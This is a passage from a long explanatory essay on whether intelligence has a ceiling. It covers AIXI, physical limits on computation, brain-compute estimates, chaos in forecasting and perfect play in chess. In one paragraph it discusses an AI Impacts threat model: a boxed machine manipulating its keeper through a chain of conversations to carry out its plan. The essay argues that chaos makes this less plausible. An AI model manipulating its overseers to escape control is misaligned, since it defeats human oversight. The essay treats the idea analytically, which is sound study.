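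If AIXI is avoiding a trap that doesn't exist, extra exploration would help correct the mistake. But an agent that explores more than AIXI can't score higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine, so the most robust agent may not be the one with the highest score.

There is a maximum score for every reference machine, but the choice of machine affects which agents come close to it. A human's distance from the maximum therefore depends on the machine as well as the human.

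### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI needs the weights, but no program can calculate them all. Calculating K for an environment requires confirming that no program shorter than K produces it. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

Hardware that uses unusual physics might make a machine faster, but it is unlikely to let the machine calculate anything ordinary computers can't. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that quantum mechanics appears to govern every physical process, that a quantum computer could simulate any such process, and that an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. Fox presents this as a well-supported belief about nature, not a theorem.

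A computer can still approximate AIXI by considering only programs up to a certain length, running each for a limited time, and then raising both limits. Genewein and colleagues report that such methods are guaranteed to improve with more computing, but that the simplest versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. There are about a billion possible strings of 30 bits, and each extra bit doubles that number.

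In principle, a real system could score as close to AIXI as we like. Rewards far in the future count for little, so an agent that made the same choices as AIXI for long enough would score almost as high, whatever it did afterwards. A finite table listing an action for each situation could match those choices, but it would be enormous, and no general method can work out the right entries. The proof that AIXI is the best possible agent therefore gives no estimate of how close engineers can get. Physical limits on speed and memory may keep real systems well below AIXI's score.

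AIXI is also an awkward model of a real machine because it isn't part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or another agent like it. A real system can be one of many copies, and other agents can modify it. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work by Meulemans and colleagues that extends the theory to agents inside a shared world.

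### Bounded and unbounded scales

The maximum on the Legg–Hutter measure might seem to settle whether intelligence is bounded. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows why it doesn't quite. Suppose a perfect agent has an intelligence I of 1, and replace I with

1/(1 − I)

Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. The order of the agents stays the same, but the new numbers grow without limit as I approaches 1.

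This transformation suits a game in which perfect play would score 1. On the Legg–Hutter measure, even AIXI loses some reward while it learns, so the top score is below 1. In the toy example, the top score is 0.625, which becomes about 2.7, so the new scale also has a maximum. Removing that maximum would require subtracting I from the top score instead of from 1.

Accuracy and the average run between mistakes are related in the same way, since only the average run can grow forever. Ord compares this infinity to one that appeared at a black hole's edge in an early mathematical description of black holes. Physicists took decades to establish that the black hole infinity came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything in nature.

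The same applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

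Which scale is better depends on its purpose. Hutter finds the original scale more natural because an agent that scores 0.001 more than another seems only slightly more intelligent. But he adds that in a competition among near-perfect agents, a tiny lead might decide who survives, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Long tasks show how this could happen. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about one job in 23,000. At 99.9% the worker finishes 37% of jobs, and at 99.99% about 90%. Each improvement is less than one percentage point on the bounded scale, but together they turn a worker who almost never finishes a job into one who usually does.

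Intelligence on the Legg–Hutter measure is bounded in the sense that one agent scores at least as high as any other possible agent. This remains true on any scale that keeps agents in the same order. But the measure doesn't show that progress near the top must have small effects.

### Where humans might stand

Nobody knows what a human would score. Hutter asks whether people are so far below AIXI that a rise towards it would look like an intelligence explosion, or close enough that even machines with enormous computing power would be "more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so". He doubts that humans are near the top but can't rule it out. He notes that some behaviour that once looked irrational makes sense once we identify its goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they appear.

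Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. He sees no good reason for the series to end with humans. He expects that machines could do better than people across a wider range of problems, even if people eventually could no longer follow what the machines were doing.

Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because machines' advantages grow with computing power. Machines can copy themselves, share what they learn, read several books in seconds, and move to better hardware.

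They estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. A decade of this growth would be a ten-billion-fold increase. For each copy of today's systems running now, there would be enough computing power to run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that the estimate is uncertain.

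Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that current methods could go well beyond the human level. AIXI consists of an ideal predictor and a planner. The researchers suggest that training language models to predict text is a limited version of ideal prediction, and that it improves with scale. Adding planning would bring the system closer to AIXI. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that giving today's models more time to think soon brings little further improvement, and that built-in assumptions that help a system learn quickly can limit it later.

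### The abstraction barrier

The main reason to expect individual systems to stay near the human level is the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing cannot form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposed it. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent with experience of the physical world can decide what the symbols should stand for.

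If he is right, a system would have to form concepts from raw sensory data and test them against the world. Genewein and colleagues point out that this could limit machines' progress to the pace of experiments. A machine might propose a new biological mechanism in a second and then wait weeks for cells to grow. It could eventually pass the human level, but more slowly than one would expect from its processing speed.

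The barrier, taken as a claim about training data, does not limit intelligence itself. AIXI learns from its own observations rather than from human writing, and its hypotheses include every computable pattern, even those for which humans have no concept. Lerchner's broader argument about symbols might also apply to AIXI, since its observations reach it as symbols that someone else has defined. But that argument is a philosophical claim about what computation can do, and it has not been proven.

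Training has also begun to move away from the conditions the hypothesis describes. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often consist of artificial practice tasks, have started to use as much computing as the initial training on text, or more. This weakens the case for a barrier if the tasks let systems discover things for themselves, but less so if people have already framed the tasks in human concepts.

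### Chollet's optimum

François Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency leads to a different upper bound, which a guessing game can illustrate. If someone has picked one of 1,024 objects and will answer only yes or no, even a perfect player needs ten questions to be sure of identifying it. A player who needs 12 can save only two, however much smarter she becomes. Chollet's comparison of raising intelligence to polishing a ball would fit her, but not a player who needs 200 questions and could still save 190.

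Genewein and colleagues state that, averaged over all computable environments, no method of prediction makes fewer mistakes than AIXI's from the same data. People probably predict much less well than this in unfamiliar environments, but nobody has measured the gap in the environments that matter to them.

AIXI is optimal only in its use of data, and it needs unlimited computing to achieve this. Ord describes Chollet's view as measuring capability per unit of input, which could include computing and built-in knowledge as well as training data. If computing is included, AIXI is infinitely inefficient. The best agent then depends on how much more computing one would use to need one fewer example, so this ceiling also depends on how the inputs are weighted.

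### Bennett's bound

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, tries to find an upper bound on intelligence that doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine. He thinks AIXI's dependence on that choice comes from a deeper mistake, which he calls computational dualism. Descartes treated the mind as separate from the body, and Bennett argues that AI researchers similarly treat software as separate from hardware. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, so in his view it makes no sense to ask how intelligent the program is by itself.

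Bennett therefore describes a mind as part of its environment. Its hardware or body gives it a vocabulary, the set of distinctions it can make. Within that vocabulary, it should adopt the least specific correct policy, which he calls the weakest. Suppose a child opens a door twice by turning a key, and it is raining both times. "Turn the key" and "turn the key when it rains" both fit her experience, but the weaker policy, "turn the key", covers more situations and is more likely to work next time. The upper bound on intelligence is the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary that best allows for weak policies.

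Bennett's bound depends more on choices than he hopes. His proof that the weakest policy is the most likely to carry over to new tasks assumes that every task is equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment is biased toward some goals. But assuming that tasks are equally likely is also a choice, and if some tasks are more common than others, a more specific policy could do better.

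Bennett adds that no real system can reach the bound, because physical systems have finite vocabularies and large vocabularies can make tasks unmanageable. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than people have supposed. His argument supports "more limited" only in comparison with an ideal like AIXI. Human brains also have finite vocabularies, and the bound doesn't show that a machine's vocabulary must be smaller than a brain's.

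## The most powerful computer that physics allows

AIXI needs unlimited computing power, which no real machine can have. Physicists have calculated the physical limits on how fast a computer can work, how much it can store and how little heat it can give off when it erases data.

### Heat, speed and memory

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the unit of information that can be either 0 or 1. The basic laws of motion never destroy information, so the content of an erased bit ends up in the random movement of molecules. The minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

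In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd explains why this doesn't limit computation itself. A step that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because you can work out the input from the output. A step that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 loses information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only steps that lose no information. In practice, computers make errors, and removing them means erasing bits.

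In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that the energy in a piece of matter limits how fast it can process information. The maximum rate he proposed, now called Bremermann's limit, is the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics.

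Lloyd reached a similar figure from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the maximum number of operations per second is

2E/πħ

For a one-kilogram computer, Lloyd counts all the energy in its mass (mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules) and gets a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting that energy among a thousand processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs a thousand times more slowly.

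Lloyd also estimates that such a computer, made from a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box, could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Its memory depends on how many distinguishable states its matter can be in.

He calls this machine the ultimate laptop, and he doesn't expect anyone to build it. All of its mass would have to become usable energy, so its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun's output. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. That figure is a better guide to what engineers might one day approach, but still very optimistic.

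The speed of light complicates the idea of the ultimate laptop as a single mind. Each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so its parts would do most of their work without exchanging information. Crushing the machine into a black hole would remove this delay, but Lloyd calculates that it would then have a memory of only 4 × 10^16 bits and evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds.

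### A kilogram of computer and a human brain

A human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, and each carries something like one signal per second. A computer that used ten operations for every signal would need to perform 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. All of these figures are uncertain, and nobody knows how much of the detail in a real neuron matters.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He put the probability that more than 10^21 is necessary at less than 10%. He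 also stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

One of Carlsmith's methods uses Landauer's limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably below this bound, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive, because a brain could exceed the bound by using steps that lose no information.

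| Operations per second for a brain | Carlsmith's view | Orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop | Orders of magnitude below a kilogram of ordinary matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of the plausible range | 38 | 27 |
| 10^15 | probably enough | 36 | 25 |
| 10^17 | high end of the plausible range | 34 | 23 |
| 10^21 | under 10% chance that more is necessary | 30 | 19 |

With the usual figures of 10^15 to 10^16, the gap is 35 or 36 orders of magnitude, about the ratio of the sun's mass to that of a grain of rice.

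The comparison slightly overstates the laptop's advantage. Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, such as multiplying two long numbers, whereas Lloyd counts elementary steps, such as flipping a bit. One multiplication can take thousands of elementary steps, so correcting for this would reduce the gap by three or four orders of magnitude. Even with that correction and the highest estimate in the table, the gap is still about 26 orders of magnitude, so human brains are far from the physical limit on computation.

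### What an extra operation buys

Lloyd's figure is calculated from constants of nature and a stated amount of energy. To turn it into a ceiling on intelligence, one would also need to know how much ability each extra operation adds, and no law of physics determines that.

In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, 400 times the amount that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to think as well as a person. But nobody had the software to make it do so.

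The benefit of extra computing power also depends on the task. Checking a list takes a fixed amount of work per record, so a computer that is 10^35 times faster can check a list 10^35 times as long in the same time. But suppose a combination lock has a row of switches, each either up or down, and gives no clue until every switch is right. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations. A computer that tries 10^15 combinations per second could be sure of opening a lock with 74 switches within a year. The ultimate laptop, trying one combination per operation, could open one with 193 switches in that time. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can have performed about 10^120 operations since the beginning of time, which would be enough to open a lock with 398 switches.

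Suppose somebody notices that the lock with 74 switches is two locks with 37 switches each, which can be opened separately. A phone that tries a billion combinations per second would open both in under five minutes. Noticing this shortens the search more than making the phone ten billion times faster would.

Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI. Adding computing power to a search that tries everything fails on nearly every realistic problem, and the breakthroughs have come from better ways of deciding what to search. They report that AI models have often improved predictably with more computing power, but this describes only the range that researchers have tested. If each further step in ability needs ten times more computing power, then 35 orders of magnitude amount to 35 steps. Nobody knows whether 35 steps would produce a slightly better scientist or something far beyond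 any scientist. If ability instead grew in proportion to computing power, the same gap would make it 10³⁵ times greater.

### Limits that more computing leaves in place

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) looks for limits on all possible minds by considering a mind that has as much thinking power, memory and computing as one likes but is still subject to the laws of physics. No lesser mind can do anything that this one can't.

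Some of these limits are mathematical, and people have already come very close to a few of them. One example, from a reader of a blog post about superintelligence, is sorting. Any method that alphabetizes a million names by comparing them two at a time needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million. No machine, however intelligent, could reduce that worst case by more than about 3%.

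Other mathematical limits are harder to interpret. Mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that for many problems the number of steps required by any method grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of towns is one example. Walsh argues that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to solve such problems, and that some of them are also hard to approximate well. But these results usually describe the worst case. Existing programs can usually find a delivery company a route between its customers that is close to the shortest.

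Genewein and colleagues also list limits that come from having to act in the world. Buildings and machines take time, energy and materials to make. A mind may need information that nobody has collected, and instruments have finite precision. Experiments that no simulation can replace have to run at their own pace.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to quickly solve our problems overlook this last point, a mistake he calls "thinkism". In his view, nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading every paper, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He adds that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out.

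Kelly is right that some questions need new data, but he underestimates what a better thinker can find in existing data. Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse from observations Tycho Brahe had already made. A smarter mind could also choose more informative experiments, and so need fewer. The need for experiments limits the speed of discovery more clearly than it limits intelligence.

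Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of general limits doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could do specific things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Someone would first have to work out how the limits apply to each task.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the prediction. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that meteorologists somehow make their measurements a million times more precise. A million is about 2^20, so the errors need 20 doublings to get back to their old size. Those take 40 days. In general,

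extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

Another millionfold improvement would buy another 40 days. Reaching a year ahead this way would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

Even 40 days is probably an overestimate. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the fine details of the weather grow faster than errors in the large patterns. Physics Today illustrates his argument with a forecasting model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include finer details, but the errors in those details might grow twice as fast. If the same were true of every further halving, a forecast good for 7 days would gain 3.5 days, then 1.75 and so on, and would never reach 14 days.

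The atmosphere therefore seems to limit weather forecasts to around two weeks ahead. Good forecasts already reach a week or more, which is at least about half the limit. Forecasts within those two weeks could still become much more accurate. People got this far with satellites and supercomputers, so their success is a poor measure of how an unaided human mind compares with the best possible one.

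Pinball shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. An error that began at the size of an atom is now a couple of centimetres, as large as the bumpers, and nobody can predict which way the ball will go next.

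In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that this doesn't follow, because the argument is about a ball bouncing by itself and a real game has a player. The critic is right that Heninger's calculation doesn't show where the limit on skill is, because a good player can catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim again, which wipes out the accumulated error. Heninger also notes that good players try to avoid the chaotic parts of the game.

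The same reply applies outside games. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that one could ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The commenter accepts that such a mind wouldn't know everything, but still expects plenty of room above the human level. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that in a conflict, a machine would need only to outsmart people, who face the same chaos.

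Chaos does make one kind of story about superhuman power less plausible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a machine in a locked box that says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that ends exactly as the machine planned. If human brains are partly chaotic, as AI Impacts suspects, small errors would accumulate at every link. A machine that could keep observing events and correcting its plan would have a much better chance than one that had to get everything right with a single sentence. The section on forecasting covers how predictable human affairs are in general.

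### Must intelligence level off?

Kelly argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence is probably finite too. He then asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" It is reasonable to think intelligence is finite, but a finite maximum can be far away, as with speed, where light travels about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

Kelly's question has a good answer for certain tasks. We are almost at the maximum in sorting, and we may be halfway to the maximum range of weather forecasts. Both answers depend on a calculation about the task. Nobody has done a similar calculation for general intelligence. Kelly offers no evidence that humans are near the maximum, and mainly asks why other people are so sure that we aren't.

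Kelly's better argument is that minds face the same trade-off as tools. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a dedicated tool. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, inspired by the No Free Lunch theorem, has developed this into a broader principle that improving one mental ability tends to weaken others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that could outcompete every other species in every environment. Evolution has never produced such an organism.

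The blogger Kaura replies to both of them in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Hoel supports his principle with savants, people who are brilliant at one thing and struggle with others. Kaura answers that savants are rare, that some of them function well in the rest of life, and that in most people strength in one mental ability goes with strength in others. The general factor found in IQ research supports this last point.

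Any real mind has limited resources, so it must face trade-offs somewhere. But a dedicated tool can outperform a Swiss Army knife even if a better Swiss Army knife is possible. Modern AI is also evidence against a strict version of the rule. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and others that have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language. The same general kind of model can do both.

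Kaura's main reply is that the trade-offs holding humans back come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain has to run on what its owner can eat and get rid of its heat. Smaller neurons could be packed more densely, which might improve thinking, but cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they would start to fire at random. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a much larger brain would take longer to coordinate its parts. Evolution also selected our ancestors for having surviving children, which depended on being likeable and resisting disease as well as on reasoning.

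These biological limits are the strongest argument for a ceiling near the human level, but they apply only to brains much like ours. Even for those brains they aren't decisive, since selective breeding might produce people well beyond today's range, as Hsu argues. The birth canal doesn't limit a computer's size, and a computer can draw megawatts of power from the grid. Computers have their own engineering problems, such as heat and the time it takes to move data between chips. Kaura shows that these problems needn't begin at the same point as the brain's, but leaves open where they do begin.

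Walsh suggests that a limit might also emerge from the complexity of intelligence rather than from any law of physics. His example is Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and applying this relationship to humans suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. This limit does constrain people, but it is derived from brain size, which suggests that it would change if the brain did. Walsh expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than those on brains, and in 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

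He also cites the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. As scientists learn more about a complex system such as the brain, each further advance requires more specialised knowledge. This could slow machines down as well as people. But it slows people partly because each specialist needs years of training and then has to communicate with the others, while one machine could have the knowledge of many specialists.

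In 2025, Jeffrey Arle called the idea that intelligence levels off the "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis". An asymptote is a value that a curve approaches without passing, like the 2 in Walsh's example of halving gains. The asymptote for intelligence could lie just above the human level or a million times higher.

Some of the brain's constraints may even help it think. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people can take in and pass on far less information than their brains process. Because speech is so slow, people have to compress what they know into simple models and general concepts. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data has less need to do this, and might never learn to. If Lawrence is right, removing a human limit won't always make a mind more intelligent. But an engineer could build the same limit into a machine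 to get its benefit.

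## Chess, where perfect play exists

The rules of chess set a ceiling on how well anyone can play. Every position has a best achievable result, which no player, however intelligent, can beat against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Programs overtook the best human players decades ago, so chess can show how far below that ceiling people were and how much they could learn from a stronger player.

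### Working back from the end

One can find the best play in tic-tac-toe by working backward from games that are nearly over. Suppose X holds both top corners, it is O's turn, and only the top middle and bottom-left squares are empty. If O takes the bottom left, X takes the top middle and wins. If O takes the top middle, X takes the bottom left, which completes no line in this game, and the game is a draw. O should therefore take the top middle, and the position counts as a draw. The values of positions with two empty squares determine the values of positions with three, and so on back to the empty board, which is also a draw. Hutter notes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could behave more intelligently than a player who followed this method.

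The same method, known as minimax, works for chess. The rules end any game that goes on too long without progress, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has proved which the starting position is, though most experts expect a draw.

The full calculation is infeasible because chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that evaluated a trillion of them per second would need more than 10^25 years. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of the board game Go. A table of every chess position, stored at one atom per position, would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's atoms. Go has about 10^170 positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

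Programs have reached the ceiling in checkers, a simpler game than chess. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw with perfect play, and their program can't lose.

### What a rating measures

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2:

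expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 400 rating points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

| Rating difference | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

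A rating difference is therefore a logarithm of the odds. Ord traces the scale to the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each player a strength and sets the odds between two players equal to the ratio of their strengths.

A rating also depends on the opponents. Suppose a world champion rated 2,800 drew one game in fifty against a perfect player and lost the rest. The champion would score 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, so these games would give the perfect player a rating of only about 3,600.

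### Estimates of the highest rating

People have tried to estimate the rating of perfect play in several ways, with very different results:

| Method | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Extend the link between rating and average error to zero error | about 3,570 |
| Judge when a player could always hold a draw | about 4,000 |
| Extend the rise in draw rates to 100% | 3,700 to 5,240 |
| Extend the gain from deeper search to a whole game | 6,870 to 10,050 |
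| Work out how often a random but sensible player would get lucky | at most 10,600 to 15,200 |

The first method rates players by the quality of their moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth evaluated human moves with a strong chess program, or engine, which they treated as a "relatively omniscient" guide. One such calibration, using the engine Rybka 3, fits a straight line to ratings and average errors and reaches a rating of 3,571 at zero error. But zero error means only that Rybka 3 detected no mistakes. Engines have since become much stronger, so the figure is closer to a test ceiling than to the ceiling of chess.

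In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, argues that draws limit how high chess ratings can go. He believes that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always force one. Two such players would never beat each other, so neither could pull ahead in the ratings. He estimates that players would reach this level at a rating of about 4,000 but gives no calculation.

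Others have tried to calculate the rating of perfect play from draw rates. Draws become more common as equally matched players get stronger, so they plot draw rates against ratings and extend the line until every game is a draw. A reader of Friedel's article got about 3,800 this way in 2010 and now thinks 3,700 may be closer. In *Perfect play*, a thread on a forum for engine programmers, a contributor called megamau got 4,400, and another such line gives about 5,240. The real curve could flatten and approach 100% without reaching it. A different contributor to the thread called the idea that perfect play is only 500 points away "very funny" and thought 2,000 to 3,000 points was more reasonable.

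Experts have misread draws before. In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that masters would soon draw almost every game, and proposed a larger board with extra pieces. Today's engines would beat any of those masters nearly every time.

The fourth method extrapolates the rating an engine gains by searching further ahead. In 2013, Diogo Ferreira published an experiment in which the engine Houdini played 24,000 games against itself at different search depths. He estimated its rating at 2,894 when it searched 20 half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead, and each extra half-move added about 66 points. If that rate continued to 80 half-moves, a typical length for a human game, the rating would be about 6,870. At 128 half-moves, about the usual length of a game between computers, it would be about 10,050. The calculation assumes that the hundredth half-move helps as much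 as the twentieth, which is doubtful.

The last method gives an upper bound by considering a player who picks at random among three sensible moves each turn, one of which always keeps the draw. In a 40-move game, this player would draw with a perfect opponent by luck at least once in 3^40 games, which limits the gap between them to about 7,750 points. If the random player is weaker than Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any human has reached, perfect play has a rating of at most about 10,600. With 64-move games, the bound rises to about 15,200.

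Perfect play doesn't have a single rating, because there are many ways to play perfectly. A perfect player only has to avoid turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Many opening moves probably keep the draw, including some that any club player would call bad. A perfect player that chose among such moves at random would often reach awkward positions without losing, so it might draw nearly every game against a top engine and end up with a similar rating. Another perfect player could choose the moves its opponent would find hardest to answer, and its rating would be much higher.

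Skill at exploiting an opponent's mistakes already shows up in odds games. A version of the engine Leela, playing without its queen, beats strong human players who would easily beat Stockfish, another top engine, at the same odds. The rules of chess set the best result a player can force, but how often a player does better than that depends on the opponent's mistakes.

### How far engines have passed people

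The best engines are now rated roughly 3,600 to 3,800, depending on the list. These ratings come mostly from games between engines, so they are only loosely comparable with Carlsen's 2,882. With a gap of 800 points, the best human player ever would expect to score about one point in 100 games.

On another scale, average loss per move, top players look close to perfect. In the Rybka 3 calibration, players rated 2,700 lost about 0.06 pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with 0.09 for players rated 2,200. Over 40 moves, 0.06 per move adds up to more than two pawns, which is usually enough to lose the game. As with the bounded and unbounded scales in the section on AIXI, a small distance from the top can have large effects.

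Whether engines are levelling off also depends on how one measures them. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. It won far more games than it lost, but with so many draws its score was only 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points. Top engines now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them start from unbalanced openings to get decisive games. In correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days about each move, nearly all top games end in draws.

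Results from the normal starting position have therefore almost stopped showing progress, while results from harder positions still do. The engines may be nearly perfect from the normal start, or they may share a weakness that none of them can exploit. In Go, a top program that was far stronger than any human in ordinary games still had a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered.

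### Perfect endings

Perfect play is already available when only a few pieces are left. An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with those pieces. To build one, a computer starts with every checkmate and works backwards. It marks each position from which a player can reach a checkmate in one move, then each position where every move allows the opponent to do so, and continues until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws. By 2012, researchers in Moscow had done this for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, a total of more than 400 trillion positions.

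The longest win with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves. An earlier table included a 262-move win with a rook and knight against two knights. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and strong chess player, wrote that the moves were beyond comprehension and that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People have learned from shorter wins. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table for queen against rook, an ending that grandmasters considered an easy win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer within the 50 moves the rules allow, from a position that could be won in 31. He failed because the computer defended in ways he didn't expect. He then studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The English grandmaster John Nunn later studied tables for five-piece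 endings and wrote books that turned some of his findings into advice for players.

Anyone with the tablebase can check a 549-move win one move at a time, just as people can check some machine-written proofs without understanding them. Nobody can follow the whole win, and the reason is less clear. The win might depend on ideas that people haven't found, or it might contain no ideas, only an enormous number of variations that happen to work out. In the second case, a far more intelligent mind would find nothing more to explain. A fair test of whether people could understand the win requires a willing explainer, and a tablebase can't fill that role because it stores results without reasons.

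### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero is a more promising teacher because, instead of looking up moves in a table, it judges positions with a neural network and searches possible continuations. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns inside the network, although it had never seen a human game.

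In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They first fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the AlphaZero positions varied in 8,269 independent ways and the human ones in 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games didn't.

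To find individual concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. The network turns every position along these lines into a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. They then looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, such that at every step

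v·z(preferred line) ≥ v·z(rejected line)

If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the inequality was reversed. Keeping the total weight small pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters.

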